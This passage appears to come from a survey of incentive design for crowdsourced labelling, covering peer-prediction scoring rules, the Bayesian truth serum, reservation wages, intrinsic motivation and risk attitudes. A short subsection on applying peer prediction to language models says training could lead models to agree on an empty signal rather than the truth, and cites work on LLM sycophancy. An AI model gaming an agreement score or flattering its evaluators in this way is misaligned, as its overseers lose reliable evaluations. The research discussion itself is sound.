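Counting only exact agreement causes trouble when there are more than two answers. Suppose workers may choose "bridge", "viaduct" or "neither", and these are the probabilities of what two honest workers see in the same photograph:

| | Colleague sees a bridge | Colleague sees a viaduct | Colleague sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker sees a bridge | 10% | 8% | 2% |
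| Worker sees a viaduct | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Worker sees neither | 2% | 0% | 66% |

A worker who sees a viaduct knows that her colleague is twice as likely to say "bridge" as "viaduct". Under a three-answer version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she averages 0.283 points if she answers honestly and 0.314 if she reports every viaduct as a bridge.

Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule they call *correlated agreement*. For each pair of answers i and j, the requester calculates

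Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

which is positive if the two answers occur together more often than chance would produce. A worker scores a point on a shared question if her answer and her colleague's form such a pair, even if the answers are different. She loses a point if her answer to another question and her colleague's answer to a third form such a pair. In the example, "bridge" and "viaduct" go together (8% against 2.4% by chance), so the rule accepts either as a match for the other. The worker then averages 0.395 points whether or not she calls viaducts bridges.

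She no longer gains by misreporting, but she doesn't lose by it either. Shnayder and colleagues call this weaker guarantee *informed truthfulness*: no pattern of reports earns more than honesty, and any pattern that ignores the question earns strictly less. Peer grading, in which students mark each other's assignments, partly motivated their work. Grades from a large online teaching platform did not meet the condition that makes exact agreement safe.

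The requester needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated, not the exact probabilities. She can estimate this from the workers' reports if there are enough questions. Researchers are still studying how much data peer prediction needs, for example in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026).

### Turning scores into prizes

Paying workers in proportion to their scores best preserves the incentive to be honest, but the company may have to pay far more than the work costs the workers. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give an example in which full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. Because the last dollar of effort raises the score by only 0.1, the company must pay $10 per point to make it worthwhile, or an average of $100 for work that costs the worker $10. If the company could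 charge workers, it could deduct $90 from everyone's payment.

Zhang and Schoenebeck propose a tournament instead. The company ranks workers by their peer-prediction scores and awards prizes by rank, so no payment is negative and the total is fixed in advance. A single large prize sometimes fails to attract workers. In their example with ten workers, a prize of $80 makes each put in $10 worth of effort, but each expects to win only $8 and so would be better off not taking part. The company therefore has to give prizes to more of them.

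Ranking gives workers a new reason to misreport. A worker who expects to finish fourth may prefer a dishonest strategy that lowers her score on average but makes it more variable, because this improves her chance of coming first. Adding random noise to everyone's score makes this gamble less attractive. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that noise can restore honesty when scores follow a bell curve and the winner takes everything. For other cases they rely on simulations of many dishonest strategies, and they concede that a strategy they didn't consider might work.

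*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger requirement that would avoid this problem, which is that an honest worker should have at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any given score, not just a higher average score. Honesty would then be best under any payment that rises with a worker's own score. One general way to meet this requirement is to use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, since a worker who can receive only two amounts always wants the best chance of the larger one. But this makes her pay depend more on luck.

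### Workers who learn by trial

Most of these proofs assume that workers calculate an equilibrium and stick to one strategy, but the players in the candy game seem to have tried different strategies and kept the ones that paid. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) ask whether workers who behave this way would learn to be honest.

One common standard for successful learning is "no regret", meaning that in the long run a worker earns about as much per task as the best single strategy would have earned her. Feng and colleagues prove that meeting this standard alone does not guarantee that workers become honest. They also show that under correlated agreement, workers who choose between strategies only by each one's total earnings so far do converge to honest reporting, provided that they exploit what they have learned fully enough. Shnayder and colleagues point to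 simulations of learning in which honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the best-paid strategy.

A proof of convergence doesn't mean that workers will converge in a reasonable time. With the mapping company's payments, a worker who let her accuracy slip from 95% to 90% would lose about 3 cents a batch. Luck alone would move her pay by around 14 cents a batch, so she would need well over a hundred batches at each level to be reasonably sure of the difference. She could learn much sooner that flipping a coin costs her 30 cents a batch.

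### Tests of the Bayesian truth serum

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for two things: her own answer, and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of people say "yes" and everyone predicted 20%, a "yes" earns log(1.5) = 0.41 and a "no" earns log(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Somebody who liked a film expects more people to have liked it than others predict, so her honest answer should score well.

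The theory works best with many respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to training language models, cites a 2012 result by Witkowski and Parkes that honesty may not be an equilibrium with only three respondents. The mapping company used three workers per photograph, so it could not rely on the theory.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Workers in the truth-serum group read that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the best-scoring third would receive 50 cents. Tails made up 43% of reported flips without the serum and 47% with it. Honest reporting would have given about 50%, so the treatment removed over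 half of the apparent cheating.

This is good evidence that the announcement worked, but not that workers maximised their scores, because the researchers did not explain the scoring to them. The theory doesn't predict honesty here, because a worker can't learn anything about other workers' coins from her own. If everyone were honest and predicted 50% heads, heads and tails would both score zero, and a worker would still earn more by reporting heads because of the extra cent. In a similar experiment with dice, workers who could see the score for each option as they answered did not report significantly more honestly than those who saw only the announcement.

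Researchers still use the method in much the same way. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) offered a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the 10% of Prolific participants with the best truth-serum scores on a subjective question. The study used the serum to encourage careful answers and did not test whether it worked.

### A bet that workers can understand

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tried a simpler rule that they could explain in full. A person who answers "yes" bets that the share of "yes" answers will exceed a published figure, and a person who answers "no" bets that it will fall below that figure. If the figure is 60% and 82% of people answer "yes", each person who answered "yes" earns 22 pence and each person who answered "no" loses 22 pence.

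In the first experiment, from May 2020, 210 people on Prolific had to guess which of two boxes of coloured balls was the real one. Before guessing, they could see one ball from the real box if they counted the zeros in a grid. Compared with a flat fee, betting raised the share who did this by 14 to 16 percentage points, and paying for correct guesses raised it by 23 points. Under all three kinds of payment, those who saw a ball generally chose the box that its colour made more likely.

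This is better evidence for the rational worker model than the truth-serum tests, because the participants knew the rule and the task took effort. They also passed up the chance to earn more by choosing the same box. If 99% had chosen the box with the 60% figure, each of them would have earned 39 pence, about twice what the researchers thought a correct honest guess might bring. Those who skipped the counting split roughly in line with the published figures. Unlike the candy players, they had no running tally to help them converge.

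In the second experiment, British students answered questions about breaches of Covid-19 guidance in October and November 2020. Students who bet were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely than those on a flat fee to admit that they had been in a given situation at least once in the past week. Showing students the previous week's figure without a bet made no significant difference. Nobody knows the true rates, so the extra admissions may not all be honest. In the first week of betting, the published figures came from a flat-fee survey. If people had under-reported in that survey, a student trying to maximise her payment would have bet on "true" whatever she had done herself. The effect persisted the following week, when the figures came from earlier bets, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

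### More activity without better answers

In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) could compare workers' reports with the truth. In October 2018, 891 workers on Mechanical Turk forecast 18 events over a week, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would pass $6,500. One group received payments based on the Brier score once the outcomes were known. Another received daily payments by correlated agreement, a third received both, and a fourth received the Brier payments along with a daily ranking by peer-prediction score. Average pay was designed to be the same across the groups.

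Workers who received peer-prediction payments returned more often and changed their forecasts more, but their final forecasts were no better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.720 with peer prediction alone and 0.725 with Brier payments alone, which was not a significant difference. Some methods of combining forecasts gave significantly worse results for the groups with daily peer-prediction payments on easy questions and on questions where news kept arriving.

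Payment maximisation could explain both results. Daily payments gave workers a reason to return but rewarded them for agreeing with other workers' reports that day, while Brier payments rewarded them for predicting the event accurately. Mandal and colleagues recommend showing workers their rank and keeping payment tied to the outcome, although they found no significant gain in accuracy from this either.

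### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions too difficult for the available supervisors to check. They aim to reward honest and informative answers over deceptive ones without a reliable answer key.

The assumption that workers maximise payment may fit models trained on agreement scores better than it fits people, since training adjusts a model to raise its score. A model needs no tutorial to explain the rule and has no wages to compare with its effort. But training could also lead models to all agree on an empty or irrelevant signal, if the rule scores that higher than the truth.

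## Motives other than the payment for the task

Gold questions, bonuses and peer prediction all rely on the assumption that a worker cares only about what the task in front of her pays. This assumption has implications for both how much and how carefully people work. Horton and Chilton tested it in 2010 by looking at how much people worked.

### The least a worker will accept

A worker's *reservation wage* is the lowest hourly pay at which she will do a task, given what else she could do with her time. A requester can't learn it just by seeing her accept a job, because someone who works for $5 an hour might have worked for $2. Horton and Chilton therefore lowered the pay for each successive piece of work until the worker stopped.

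Their workers clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten. The total pay for y blocks was

M × (1 − 2^(−y/10))

where M is a ceiling that the pay approaches but never reaches. The first ten blocks earned half of M and the next ten a quarter. Workers saw what the next block would pay and could stop at any point. Suppose M is 10 cents and a block takes six seconds. The tenth block then pays at a rate of $2.15 an hour and the eleventh at $2.01, so a worker who stops after ten blocks has a reservation wage somewhere between the two. The rate halves every ten blocks, so a worker who carries on to 20 will accept about $1 an hour.

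Horton and Chilton pooled two experiments and estimated a median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Many American workers wanted to remain free to work for less than the minimum wage. In *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work*, Mankar, Shah and Lease (2017) told workers that they couldn't do a task because it paid less than their local minimum wage. Of the 241 Americans who commented, 121 opposed the policy and 55 supported it. But reservation wages change with people's alternatives. *Crowdworker Economics in the Gig Economy* (Jacques and Kristensson, 2019) reports surveys in which unemployment among US workers on Mechanical Turk fell from 40% in 2012–13 to 30% in 2017–18, which should have raised their reservation wages.

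The first of the two experiments varied the difficulty. Some of the 92 workers saw bars that were close together and took about 6 seconds per block. The others saw bars that were far apart and took about 11. The second group earned little more than half as much per minute, so a payment maximiser in that group should have stopped 8 or 9 blocks sooner, unless she was already doing the minimum. Both groups averaged about 20 blocks. With so few workers, the experiment could have missed a difference of several blocks. Horton and Chilton also suggest that people may not notice a few extra seconds, or may judge pay by the task rather than by the hour.

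The second experiment capped pay at 10 cents for half of its 198 workers and at 30 cents for the other half. About 42% of the lower-paid group stopped before ten blocks, compared with 27% of the better-paid group, so pay mattered. But under this formula, tripling the ceiling should add about 16 blocks for anyone who does more than the minimum. The averages were 21.3 blocks with the lower ceiling and 24.1 with the higher one, a difference no larger than its standard error.

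The estimates of reservation wages show the same problem. The typical estimate was $1.56 an hour in the better-paid group and 71 cents in the other, although workers were assigned to the groups at random and did the same task. If these were really the lowest wages people would accept, they should not have depended on what the researchers offered.

### Stopping at a round number

Horton and Chilton think that some of their workers were *target earners*, who work until they reach a sum they have in mind. In the better-paid group, 33 of 99 workers stopped at a total divisible by 5 cents, compared with about 22 expected if workers had no preference for such totals. They calculated that chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

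*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012), a later experiment on labelling medical images, gives a cleaner example. Only 16 of 2,471 people stopped at exactly one dollar, but just one stopped at $1.02 and nobody at 98 cents. Pay fell to 2 cents an image by the ninth image and then stayed there, and workers reached a dollar at the 32nd image. The 33rd image paid as much as the 32nd, so the only thing special about stopping at a dollar was the round number.

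Target earning contradicts the model because a payment maximiser compares the next payment with the effort of earning it, regardless of what she has already earned. A target earner may even do less work when pay rises. If she wants $6 a day, she will label five of the mapping company's batches at $1.20 each, but only four if the company raises the pay to $1.50.

Workers in the clicking experiment had little to lose by behaving like this. A worker who would stop after 20 blocks at the lower rate should do about 36 at the higher rate. If she stopped at 20 anyway, she would be only about 2 cents worse off, after allowing for the value of her time.

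In *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023) looked for target earning with more money at stake. In the summer of 2015, 1,158 workers on Mechanical Turk typed out German text from images for 15 cents an image. After the sixth image, the researchers raised the pay by a fifth for some workers, cut it by a fifth for others and left it unchanged for the rest.

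| Pay per image after the sixth | Share of those who reached this point who quit at once | Average number of images, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rose to 18 cents | 5.5% | 14.6 |
| Stayed at 15 cents | 14.0% | 13.4 |
| Fell to 12 cents | 31.8% | 11.0 |

Workers stayed longer after the rise and stopped sooner after the cut, the opposite of what would have happened if most had been target earners. A worker whose pay fell might have left to reach her target on somebody else's task, but this can't explain why workers whose pay rose stayed longer.

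Doerrenberg and colleagues emphasise that the pay cut had about twice the effect of the pay rise. The cut raised the quit rate by 17.8 percentage points, while the rise lowered it by 8.5. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.046), and it may largely reflect the choice of measure. Only 14% of workers quit when their pay stayed the same, so no rise could have lowered the rate by 17.8 points. The two effects are nearly equal in proportional terms, since the rise divided the quit rate by 2.5 and the cut multiplied it by 2.3. The researchers find the results consistent with an ordinary model of labour supply, in which each extra cent is worth slightly less than the one before.

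Target earning therefore seems to be real but uncommon. A requester who raises pay can expect more work, though perhaps much less than the model predicts.

### Work that seems to matter

Workers may also care about what the work is for. Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to click on the centre of each cell in medical images of 90 cells each. They told one group that the cells were tumour cells and that the labels would help cancer researchers. They told a second group only that they were looking for "objects of interest". They told a third group the same, and also that nobody would record their work. All three groups were offered the same pay, starting at 10 cents for the first image.

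| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within five pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, for research | 80.6% | 45.6% | 93.0% |
| Objects of interest | 76.2% | 37.1% | 90.4% |
| Objects of interest, work not recorded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 88.3% |

Giving the work a purpose led more people to start and more of them to continue, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. Telling workers that their labels would not be recorded did not significantly reduce how much work they did, but it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points on a stricter measure that counted only clicks within two pixels of the centre. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that workers have no reason to be careful if nobody will check, which is consistent with payment maximisation. Workers in this group also rated the task as no less meaningful than the second group did,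 so a lost sense of purpose probably did not make them careless.

But the third group's accuracy is also the result that fits the model least well. A worker who cares only about payment and believes that nobody will record her clicks has no reason to place them accurately, yet these workers still marked 88% of the cells to within five pixels. Some may have disbelieved the warning or feared rejection anyway. Others were presumably just doing the job they had agreed to do, like the players who reported their sweets truthfully for a flat fee in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

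### Small payments and intrinsic motivation

People have *intrinsic motivation* when they do something for its own sake. Payment may not simply add to this motivation, so a requester could do harm by offering a bonus. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found a case where a small bonus did harm.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa took a quiz of 50 questions, most of which called for reasoning or calculation. Every student received 60 shekels for coming. The students were split into four groups of 40, which earned either nothing extra or 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each right answer. Students did best at 1 and 3 shekels, but those offered 0.1 did worse than those offered nothing extra. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median student got 24 answers right in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group. Within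 the 1-shekel group, the first and third quartiles were also 13 answers apart, so scores also varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to pay.

At 0.1 shekels per right answer, a perfect score would have added only 5 shekels to the 60 that students already had. In an earlier version of the study, *Pay Enough* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that mentioning money changed how students saw the situation. In their account, students who were offered no bonus felt that they had agreed to do their best, while those who were offered one weighed the effort against a trivial reward. The researchers also told 53 other students that they would receive 1 shekel for each right answer another person gave, and asked whether they would offer that person 0.1 shekels of it. The vast majority chose to offer the bonus, even though it led to worse results than offering none.

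DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tried a similarly tiny payment on online workers in May 2015, as part of a much larger comparison. They paid 9,861 people on Mechanical Turk a flat dollar to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Eighteen groups of about 550 received different offers, including these:

| Offer on top of the dollar | Average points |
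|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, for the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, for the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

The lowest rate raised output by 24%, although a worker who scored 1,883 at that rate earned only one extra cent. About 35% of the 208 academic experts who forecast the results expected this rate to lower output.

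The two experiments need not conflict. Students may enjoy a quiz or take pride in a good score, but pressing two keys for ten minutes gives little enjoyment that a payment could reduce. DellaVigna and Pope make this point. Most labelling is probably closer to the key-pressing, but a requester whose questions are interesting has more reason to worry about offering too small a bonus.

Three other groups received an appeal instead of money. The researchers told one group that many earlier participants had scored over 2,000, promised to show another how they ranked, and asked the third to try as hard as they could because the researchers were interested in the results. These appeals cost nothing and raised output by 15% to 21%, but even the smallest piece rate raised it more. Chandler and Horton (2011), in *Labor Allocation in Paid Crowdsourcing*, also found money more effective than other incentives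 at steering workers between tasks. However, a prominently displayed non-monetary incentive worked about as well as a less noticeable monetary one.

Online workers were good judges of what motivates them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 762 of them to forecast the results of the same experiment. The ranking of offers by the workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Asking workers may therefore help a requester choose between a bonus and an appeal.

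All this concerns how fast people press keys. It doesn't show that an appeal would make anyone better at recognising a bridge.

### An approval rating at stake

The workers who scored 1,521 points for no bonus may still have had something to gain, so their effort is not necessarily strong evidence against the model. DellaVigna and Pope approved everybody's work, but they acknowledge that participants may have expected otherwise. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 80%, so everyone who took part had a rating to protect.

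Workers do think about the risk of having their work rejected. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analysed comments that Mechanical Turk workers made about the site's terms, and 437 of the 1,092 comments dealt with rejected work.

Suppose a worker's approval rate is exactly 95%, the minimum that Shah and Zhou set for their trial. One rejection takes her below it, and she needs 19 approved tasks to get back. If each task she can do in the meantime pays 10 cents less than the ones she no longer qualifies for, she loses $1.90. A rejected batch from the mapping company would also cost her $1.20 in pay. If careless work is 10 percentage points more likely to be rejected, being careful is worth 31 cents to her, just enough to justify 30 cents' worth of effort. Counting only the lost pay, it would be worth 12 cents. The flat fee therefore acts as a larger bonus for quality than it does in Ho and colleagues'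 model, which counts only the lost pay.

The size of this hidden bonus varies greatly between workers. A worker with 4,900 approvals out of 5,000 could receive 157 rejections in a row without falling below 95%, so one rejection would hardly matter to her. The bonus also depends on whether requesters carry out the threat of rejection. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, in an article for CloudResearch, observe that academic researchers are often reluctant to reject anyone, partly because of ethics rules and partly out of concern for the workers. Workers who have noticed this have less reason to be careful.

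The German transcriptions were about 97% accurate whether pay had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Doerrenberg and colleagues point out that workers who resented the cut would have risked their ratings by typing badly. This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the threat of rejection, and copying printed text may be easy to do well.

A worker who cares about her rating departs mildly from the rational worker model, since she is still maximising her payments, but over a longer period than a single task. Pride and a sense of purpose are harder to fit into the model.

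### Can the broader model be wrong?

A defender of the model can add all these motives to the worker's utility function. She then maximises

E[payment] + future pay at stake + value of doing the work well − effort cost

and careful work for a flat fee no longer contradicts the theory. The trouble is that careless work doesn't contradict it either. If she is careful, she must value good work, and if she is careless, she must not. The condition that Horton and Chilton give for working at all has the same weakness:

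w + a − d ≥ ω

Here w is the hourly pay, a and d are the pleasant and unpleasant sides of the job expressed in money, and ω is the reservation wage. Nobody observes a or d, so a researcher can always choose values that fit what a worker has done, but this only redescribes her behaviour.

The best reply is to measure the extra term in one situation and use it to predict another. DellaVigna and Pope assume that a worker picks the number of points e that maximises

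(s + p)e − c(e)

where p is the piece rate, c(e) is the cost of effort, and s stands for every other reason to score a point. They estimated s and the shape of c from three groups, those earning nothing, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. With no further adjustment, the model predicted 2,116 points for a group earning 4 cents, who scored 2,132. It predicted 1,893 for the group earning 1 cent per 1,000 points, who scored 1,883. An empty theory could not have made those predictions.

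The success is limited, however. The term s helps predict how workers respond to different piece rates, but the estimates imply that it was worth only about a thousandth of a cent over the whole ten minutes, too little to be a realistic measure of anyone's sense of duty. The model also couldn't have predicted the effect of an unconditional gift or an appeal, because each changes s by an amount that researchers can learn only by trying it. Explaining the donations required another addition to the model. A worker who cared how much the Red Cross received should have pressed faster for 10 cents than for 1, but workers barely did. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that people enjoyed giving, whatever the amount.

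An experiment can contradict even a broad model if the model's extra terms have to stay the same when the pay changes. The second clicking experiment did this. Both groups did identical work, so a and d were the same for both, and no values of a and d could explain why one group's reservation wage was twice the other's. Gneezy and Rustichini challenge this restriction, arguing that a small payment changes how much people value the work itself. If the extra terms can change freely with every payment, no experiment on payment could contradict the model, and the objection that it can explain any result is correct.

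The restriction determines whether a requester can safely offer a small bonus. Suppose a worker needs 30 cents to make careful work worth the effort, and her pride in it is worth 35 cents to her. She is careful without a bonus. On the four-out-of-five gold test described earlier, a 14-cent bonus makes care worth another 10 cents. If she keeps her pride, the requester has wasted a little money. If the bonus destroys it, the 10 cents is too little to justify the effort, and her work gets worse. A 41-cent bonus would keep her careful in either case, so the money-only calculation gives a safe bonus, though often an expensive one.

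The rational worker model is a less reliable guide to what an answer means under the double-or-nothing rule. In Shah and Zhou's bridge task, answering when she should have skipped could cost a worker less than a fifth of a cent. If she felt that skipping was lazy and would give up even one cent to avoid that feeling, she would answer, and the requester would wrongly conclude that her confidence was above two-thirds.

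## Attitudes to risk, misjudged confidence and misunderstood rules

Under the double-or-nothing rule, even a worker who cares only about money will use T as her threshold for skipping only if she values money linearly, knows how accurate she is and understands what the rule pays. If any of these conditions is not met, the requester will misread both her answers and her skips.

### A worker who dislikes risk

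Suppose a worker values a payment of x at x^r, where r is between 0 and 1. The smaller r is, the more she dislikes risk. Suppose also that the minimum payment is zero, so she earns nothing if she answers a gold question wrong.

A right answer multiplies her bonus by 1/T, so it multiplies her utility by (1/T)^r. A wrong answer reduces her utility to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged. If she answers with confidence p, her expected utility is therefore multiplied by p/T^r, and she should answer only if

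p > T^r

When r = 1, this is the threshold the requester chose. When T = 1/2 and r = 1/2, the threshold is 0.71, so the worker skips a question if she is 70% confident in her answer.

The worker described earlier was 90%, 70% and 40% confident on three gold questions. With square-root utility, she answers only the first instead of the first two, and her expected bonus falls from 25.2 cents to 18 cents. The mapping company loses an answer that was probably right and wrongly concludes that she was less than 50% confident in it. Extra gold questions make her bonus riskier, but with this kind of utility they don't move the threshold any further, because she makes the same comparison on each question.

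Shah and Zhou prove that the requester can correct for this by paying

U⁻¹(product)

where the product is the usual double-or-nothing calculation, done in units of utility instead of cents. With square-root utility, doubling a worker's utility means quadrupling her money. The bonus for three gold questions would then be 1.25 cents if she skipped them all, and 5, 20 or 80 cents if she answered one, two or three correctly and skipped the rest. The original rule pays 10, 20, 40 and 80 cents.

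However, the requester must know U to make this correction. Suppose the company adopts the corrected rule but a worker is risk-neutral. A right answer now quadruples her bonus, so she should answer whenever she is more than 25% confident. On a question with three options, she should guess even if she has no idea, because a blind guess is right a third of the time. Workers presumably differ in how much they dislike risk, so any single correction will be wrong for many of them.

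Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, suggest getting around this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. In the double-or-nothing scheme, the worker would start with a 12.5% chance of 80 cents, and each right answer would double that chance. Because only two payments are possible, her threshold is T again. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, combined this kind of payment with Brier's scoring rule and found evidence that people then behaved as if they valued money linearly.

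### Can anyone dislike risk over a few cents?

The correction is unnecessary if workers are risk-neutral about such small sums. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin gave the best-known argument that they should be, provided they maximise expected utility and judge every gamble by its effect on their total wealth.

The argument works for a single gold question that pays 40 cents for a skip and 80 cents for a right answer. Suppose a worker would skip at 70% confidence however much money she had. Let a be the value to her of the first 40 cents and b the value of the next 40. Skipping is worth a, and answering is worth 0.7(a + b). Since she prefers to skip, b is at most 3/7 of a. The same holds at every level of wealth, so each further 40 cents is worth at most 3/7 as much as the 40 cents before it. These values add up to at most 1.75a, so no sum of money can be worth more to her than that.

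The same reasoning applies to losses. Losing 40 cents would lower her utility by at least 7/3 of a, or about 2.33a. She would therefore turn down a coin flip that lost her 40 cents on tails and won her a million dollars on heads, which nobody would do. In Rabin's own example, a person who always refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip for any prize.

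So either workers don't skip at 70%, or they do and are not judging the bonus by its effect on their total wealth. There is good evidence that people often judge gambles one at a time. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two choices together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss. The risky gain and the certain loss would have left them $10 better off in either outcome, at the same odds, but they could see this only by adding the two choices together. Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in 2009. This time 28% chose the inferior pair, and they estimated that 89% of people judge such choices separately.

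A worker's threshold depends heavily on what she counts as part of the gamble. With square-root utility and the 40-or-80-cent question, it is 71% if she considers the bonus alone, 53% if she adds in her $1.20 base payment, and 50.01% if she adds in $500 of savings. Shah and Zhou argue that luck averages out over many tasks. Their arithmetic may be sound, but a worker who thinks about each batch by itself will not take that averaging into account.

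### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* describes how people judge gambles, and it differs from expected utility theory in three ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point instead of valuing their total wealth. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones short of certainty.

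Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these effects in 1992. By their estimates, people value a gain of x at x^0.88, count a loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and treat a probability of 70% as if it were only about 56%. A worker who fits these estimates answers the 40-or-80-cent question only if she is more than 67% confident. Most of the shift from 50% comes from how she weighs probabilities, because her utility for gains is nearly linear.

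Her threshold rises further, to about 78%, if she thinks of the 40 cents as already hers, because a wrong answer is then a loss. Shah and Zhou's instructions for the bridge task invited this view by telling workers, "You start with 5.9 cents of bonus", and warning that a wrong answer would reduce it to zero. The same rule might produce fewer skips if the instructions described only what a worker could gain.

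Easley and Ghosh (2015), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, ask how prospect theory should change the contract a requester offers. In their model, workers decide whether to take part but not how carefully to work, and the requester has a fixed budget. If workers maximise expected utility and don't enjoy risk, the best contract pays each worker a fixed sum regardless of quality, so the requester doesn't have to pay them extra for bearing risk.

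Prospect theory can reverse this result, because a small chance of a large prize looks better to workers than it is. A contest in which the winner takes everything attracts more workers than fixed pay if

weight given to a probability of c/W > (pain of losing c) ÷ (value of winning W)

where c is what taking part costs each worker and W is the prize. With the 1992 estimates, the prize must be more than about 52 times the cost. If taking part costs $1, a budget of $100 can hire 100 workers at a fixed dollar each, or attract about 134 to a contest. A budget of $20 can hire 20 workers but attracts only about 12 to a contest, because each entrant's chance of winning is too large for her to exaggerate it much.

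A contest therefore seems a poor way to buy ordinary labels, which need many small payments. The assumption about effort is another serious limitation. Easley and Ghosh base it partly on Mason and Watts's results, but the experiments by Ho and colleagues show that it fails for some tasks. The mapping company can't use a result about how many workers turn up to predict whether a bonus would make them more careful.

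The company also cannot simply replace the risk-neutral worker with an average one from prospect theory. Easley and Ghosh cite a later study in which about 80% of subjects weighted probabilities in a markedly non-linear way, but about one in five did not.

### A worker who misjudges her own accuracy

The skip threshold, T, applies to a worker's confidence, but the requester is paying for her accuracy. To compare the effects of risk attitudes and misjudged confidence, suppose a worker's real accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across yes-or-no questions, and T is 75%. A worker who is overconfident by ten percentage points believes she is 85% likely to be right when the real chance is 75%.

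| Worker | Answers if her real accuracy is above | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Dislikes risk (r = 1/2) | 86.6% | 27% | 93.3% |
| Overconfident by 10 points | 65% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Underconfident by 10 points | 85% | 30% | 92.5% |
| Dislikes risk and is overconfident by 10 points | 76.6% | 47% | 88.3% |

For each row, the share answered is the distance from the cutoff to 100%, divided by 50 percentage points. The accuracy is the midpoint between the cutoff and 100%.

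If the mapping company's workers dislike risk, they will answer only 27% of the questions. A company that trusts the model will conclude that the photographs are hard and that the workers were less than 75% sure of every question they skipped. It might send all the skipped photographs to an expert, although the workers would have been at least 75% accurate on nearly a third of them. It will also underestimate the accuracy of the answers it receives. If it assumes that confidence is spread evenly above the 75% threshold, it will expect 87.5% of them to be correct, when 93.3% are.

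Overconfident workers cause the more dangerous mistake. They answer 70% of the questions, so the company concludes that the photographs are easy or the workers skilled. It again expects 87.5% accuracy but gets 82.5%. It also believes that every answer had at least a 75% chance of being right, but two in seven had a lower chance.

The company can't identify the cause from the number of skips. Workers who dislike risk and workers who are underconfident produce almost the same figures, but a change in the payment rule might help the first group, while the second needs feedback on how often they are right. In the last row, the effects of two false assumptions nearly cancel out. The company would see 47% of the questions answered at 88.3% accuracy and might well take this as confirmation of the model. If it then removed the risk, for example by paying in chances of a prize, the workers' overconfidence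 would no longer be offset and their answers would get worse.

The company can use gold questions to detect the difference between 87.5% and 82.5%, but it needs about 200 answers before the gap equals two standard errors. If each overconfident worker sees three gold questions and answers about two, that takes around 100 workers. The company can then detect a problem in the group, but it still won't know which workers are overconfident.

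Shah and Zhou's simulations with imperfect confidence don't settle how much this matters, because the simulated errors went in both directions. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If labellers follow the same pattern, they will be most overconfident on the photographs that the company wants them to skip.

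The company could try to correct for overconfidence by asking workers how sure they are and comparing their replies with their accuracy on gold questions. But this requires honest replies, and paying workers to give them depends on the third premise.

### Telling people how the rule pays

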